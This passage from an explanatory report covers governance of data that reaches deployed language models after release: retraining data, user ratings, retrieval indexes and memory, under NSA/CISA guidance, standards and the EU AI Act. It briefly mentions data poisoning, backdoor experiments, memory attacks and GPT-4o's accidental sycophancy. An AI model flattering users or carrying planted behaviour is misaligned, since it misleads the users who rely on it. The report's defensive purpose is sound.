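An order to delete a large language model could cost a company far more than a fine, because the company would also lose everything the model had learned from other data. Unlearning the unapproved data wouldn't satisfy such an order. Records of which data went into each checkpoint could limit the loss by showing which earlier versions weren't trained on that data. Without these records, a company might struggle to show that it should be allowed to keep any of its models.

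### What the voluntary guidance adds

The most specific government advice on data after release is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA, a US intelligence agency, wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

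The guidance contains ten practices, including encryption, access controls and secure deletion. These recommendations bear most directly on new data and feedback:

- Test the model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it, and protect that data as carefully as the original training data.
- Keep a signed record of data changes to which people can add entries but which they can't secretly rewrite.
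- Have the person who revises a dataset sign the revision. This includes the human ratings used to train a model.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.
- Avoid data collected automatically from the web if the organisation lacks the resources to examine it.

Some of the advice looks doubtful in light of the experiments. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from ordinary changes in its input, and abrupt ones from an attack. An operator that relied on this rule could easily misdiagnose three cases. GPT-4o's sudden flattery was an accident, some of the simulated attacks on agent memory changed behaviour gradually, and the insecure model in *LLM Hypnosis* showed hardly any change on a general test.

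If there are only a few poisoned examples, the guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber them. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this works best when the clean data contradicts the planted behaviour.

Three other sets of guidance deal more with organisation than with individual inputs.

| Document | Status | What it adds for data after release |
|---|---|---|
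| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | Voluntary | Plans for monitoring, user feedback, incident response, recovery and managing changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | A documented process for recording where data came from, and an agreed division of duties with suppliers and customers |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | New security tests after major updates, and logs that staff analyse for signs of poisoning or drift |

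NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI specifically mentions checking the data used for retrieval-augmented generation, which many general standards leave out.

An organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that the auditor found a suitable management process, but not that every document in the index is correct. The shop could be certified and still give customers the wrong return period if the employee responsible for policies approved the wrong file.

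### Who can stop or repair a bad input

No single party controls every route into the system.

| Party | What it can do | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Choose which ratings to train on, and restore an earlier checkpoint | Correct a customer's internal documents |
| Deploying organisation | Choose sources, limit memory, keep logs and switch off tools | Inspect the model's training data |
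| Data owner | Correct a document and mark old versions as out of date | Find every copy that an AI system has made |
| User | Report errors, delete personal memories and opt out of training | Repair an index or memory that others control |

In the shop's case, the returns manager owns the policy and the shop is the deploying organisation. The company that supplies the language model can't be expected to know that the return period has changed from 60 days to 30.

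The AI Act assigns most duties to the provider of a high-risk system and some to the organisation that uses it. If that organisation controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring approval of a company's own sources. The organisation must also monitor the system. If the system appears to create a serious risk, the organisation must tell the provider and suspend use.

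If the retailer in CERRE's example substantially modifies its recruitment system, it becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider then has to share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Since the 2026 amendments, it can be fined for failing to cooperate. The original provider can avoid these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

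Tuning a general-purpose model is less likely to shift responsibility. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. They suggest a threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A shop that tuned a large model on a few thousand ratings would use far less.

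The rules on telling others about a change are weaker. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies someone else's system to notify the original provider. A provider that serves thousands of customers through an API may also be unable to see what they do with its model. A contract can fill some of this gap by requiring the provider to give notice before changing a model, keep the old version available during tests, and name a contact for reporting bad outputs.

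When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office now usually supervises the system. The office can order the company to keep relevant data and documents, but a company that never recorded the origin of its feedback would have no record of it to keep. To enforce certain orders, the office can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income for each day of delay.

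### A change-control process

Change control means deciding who may change a system, what they must check first and how they can reverse the change. The process below is an example for the shop and isn't legally required.

| Change | Who decides | Check before use | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source for the index | Manager responsible for the subject | Read a sample and rerun common questions | Owner, permitted use and review date |
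| New version of an approved document | Owner of the document | Compare the old and new wording | Both versions and the reason |
| New type of shared memory | Manager of the assistant | Try to store false and irrelevant facts | What it may store, who can see it and when it expires |
| Ratings used for tuning | Manager of the assistant and a data protection adviser | Limit ratings per account and review unusual groups | Dataset version, filters and exclusions |
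| New checkpoint | Manager of the assistant | Compare answers from the old and new versions | Test results and how to restore the old version |
| Urgent removal of a suspected error | Any trained employee on duty | None | What the employee hid, when and why |

An urgent removal should hide an item instead of deleting it, so that a mistaken or dishonest complaint does not lead to the loss of the correct policy. Another employee could then review the decision within one working day.

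Suppose the support team wants the assistant to use old tickets, because they contain useful answers about damaged parcels. The request would go through these steps:

1. The support team names the source, its purpose and an owner. It notes that customers can write to the source.
2. Staff put the tickets in a separate test index and ask 50 common questions with and without them. The tickets improve six answers about parcels but change four answers about returns from 30 days to a longer period.
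3. The managers responsible for returns and deliveries can approve the source, approve it with limits, send it back for changes or reject it. They approve closed tickets about damaged parcels for staff use only, and exclude tickets about returns.
4. The assistant's manager adds the approved tickets and saves the previous state of the index.
5. After two weeks, staff check a sample of real answers. The approval expires after six months unless the managers renew it.

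The record would contain the request, the test results, the decision and the names of the people who made it. If a ticket later caused a wrong answer, staff could see whether somebody had missed it in the test or added it afterwards.

Approving every memory entry this way would be impractical. The managers could instead approve some types of entry, such as a customer's preferred language, and forbid others, such as refund terms or bank details. Software would enforce those limits and ask for confirmation in unusual cases.

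### The case for approval, and its cost

Stricter approval makes the most sense where an error would spread widely or be hard to reverse. In Korn, a single wrong passage was enough to change many answers, and the effects of bad training data are even harder to remove.

But most changes to a company's documents are probably corrections, and waiting for approval keeps the old errors in use. This delay can outweigh the benefit of a review. In an invented example, a shop makes 100 changes a year. Ninety each correct an error that causes 10 wrong answers a day, and ten each introduce such an error, which staff would notice after 30 days without a review. A review catches eight of those ten and so prevents 2,400 wrong answers, but each day it delays the 90 corrections allows 900. If the review takes three days, it causes more wrong answers than it prevents.

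wrong answers prevented = 8 × 10 × 30 = 2,400

wrong answers caused by waiting d days = 90 × 10 × d = 900d

The review prevents 2,400 wrong answers but causes 900 for each day it takes, so it breaks even at about 2.7 days. A one-day review prevents 1,500 more wrong answers than it causes, while a five-day review causes 2,100 more than it prevents. The break-even time would be longer if each wrong answer from a bad change did more damage, as a false bank account number would.

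CERRE similarly objects that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems. A provider might leave a known fault in place because fixing it would trigger a new assessment. The concern is reasonable, but CERRE gives no measurements of how often this happens. Not every fix would be expensive, either, because EU product guidance lets a company reuse tests and documents for the parts that a change doesn't affect.

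Slow approval can also drive employees to shadow AI. If an employee needs an answer today and the approved assistant won't have the right document for two weeks, they may paste the document into a private chatbot account. This keeps the unapproved document out of the official assistant, but the shop then has no log of the chat, no control over the chatbot's memory and perhaps no say in whether the provider trains on the chat.

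Temporary approval would reduce that temptation. The shop could let one team use a new document for a week, mark it as unreviewed in every answer that uses it, and keep it out of shared memory and training. Staff could get an answer the same day, and the document would drop out of the index if nobody approved it by the end of the week.
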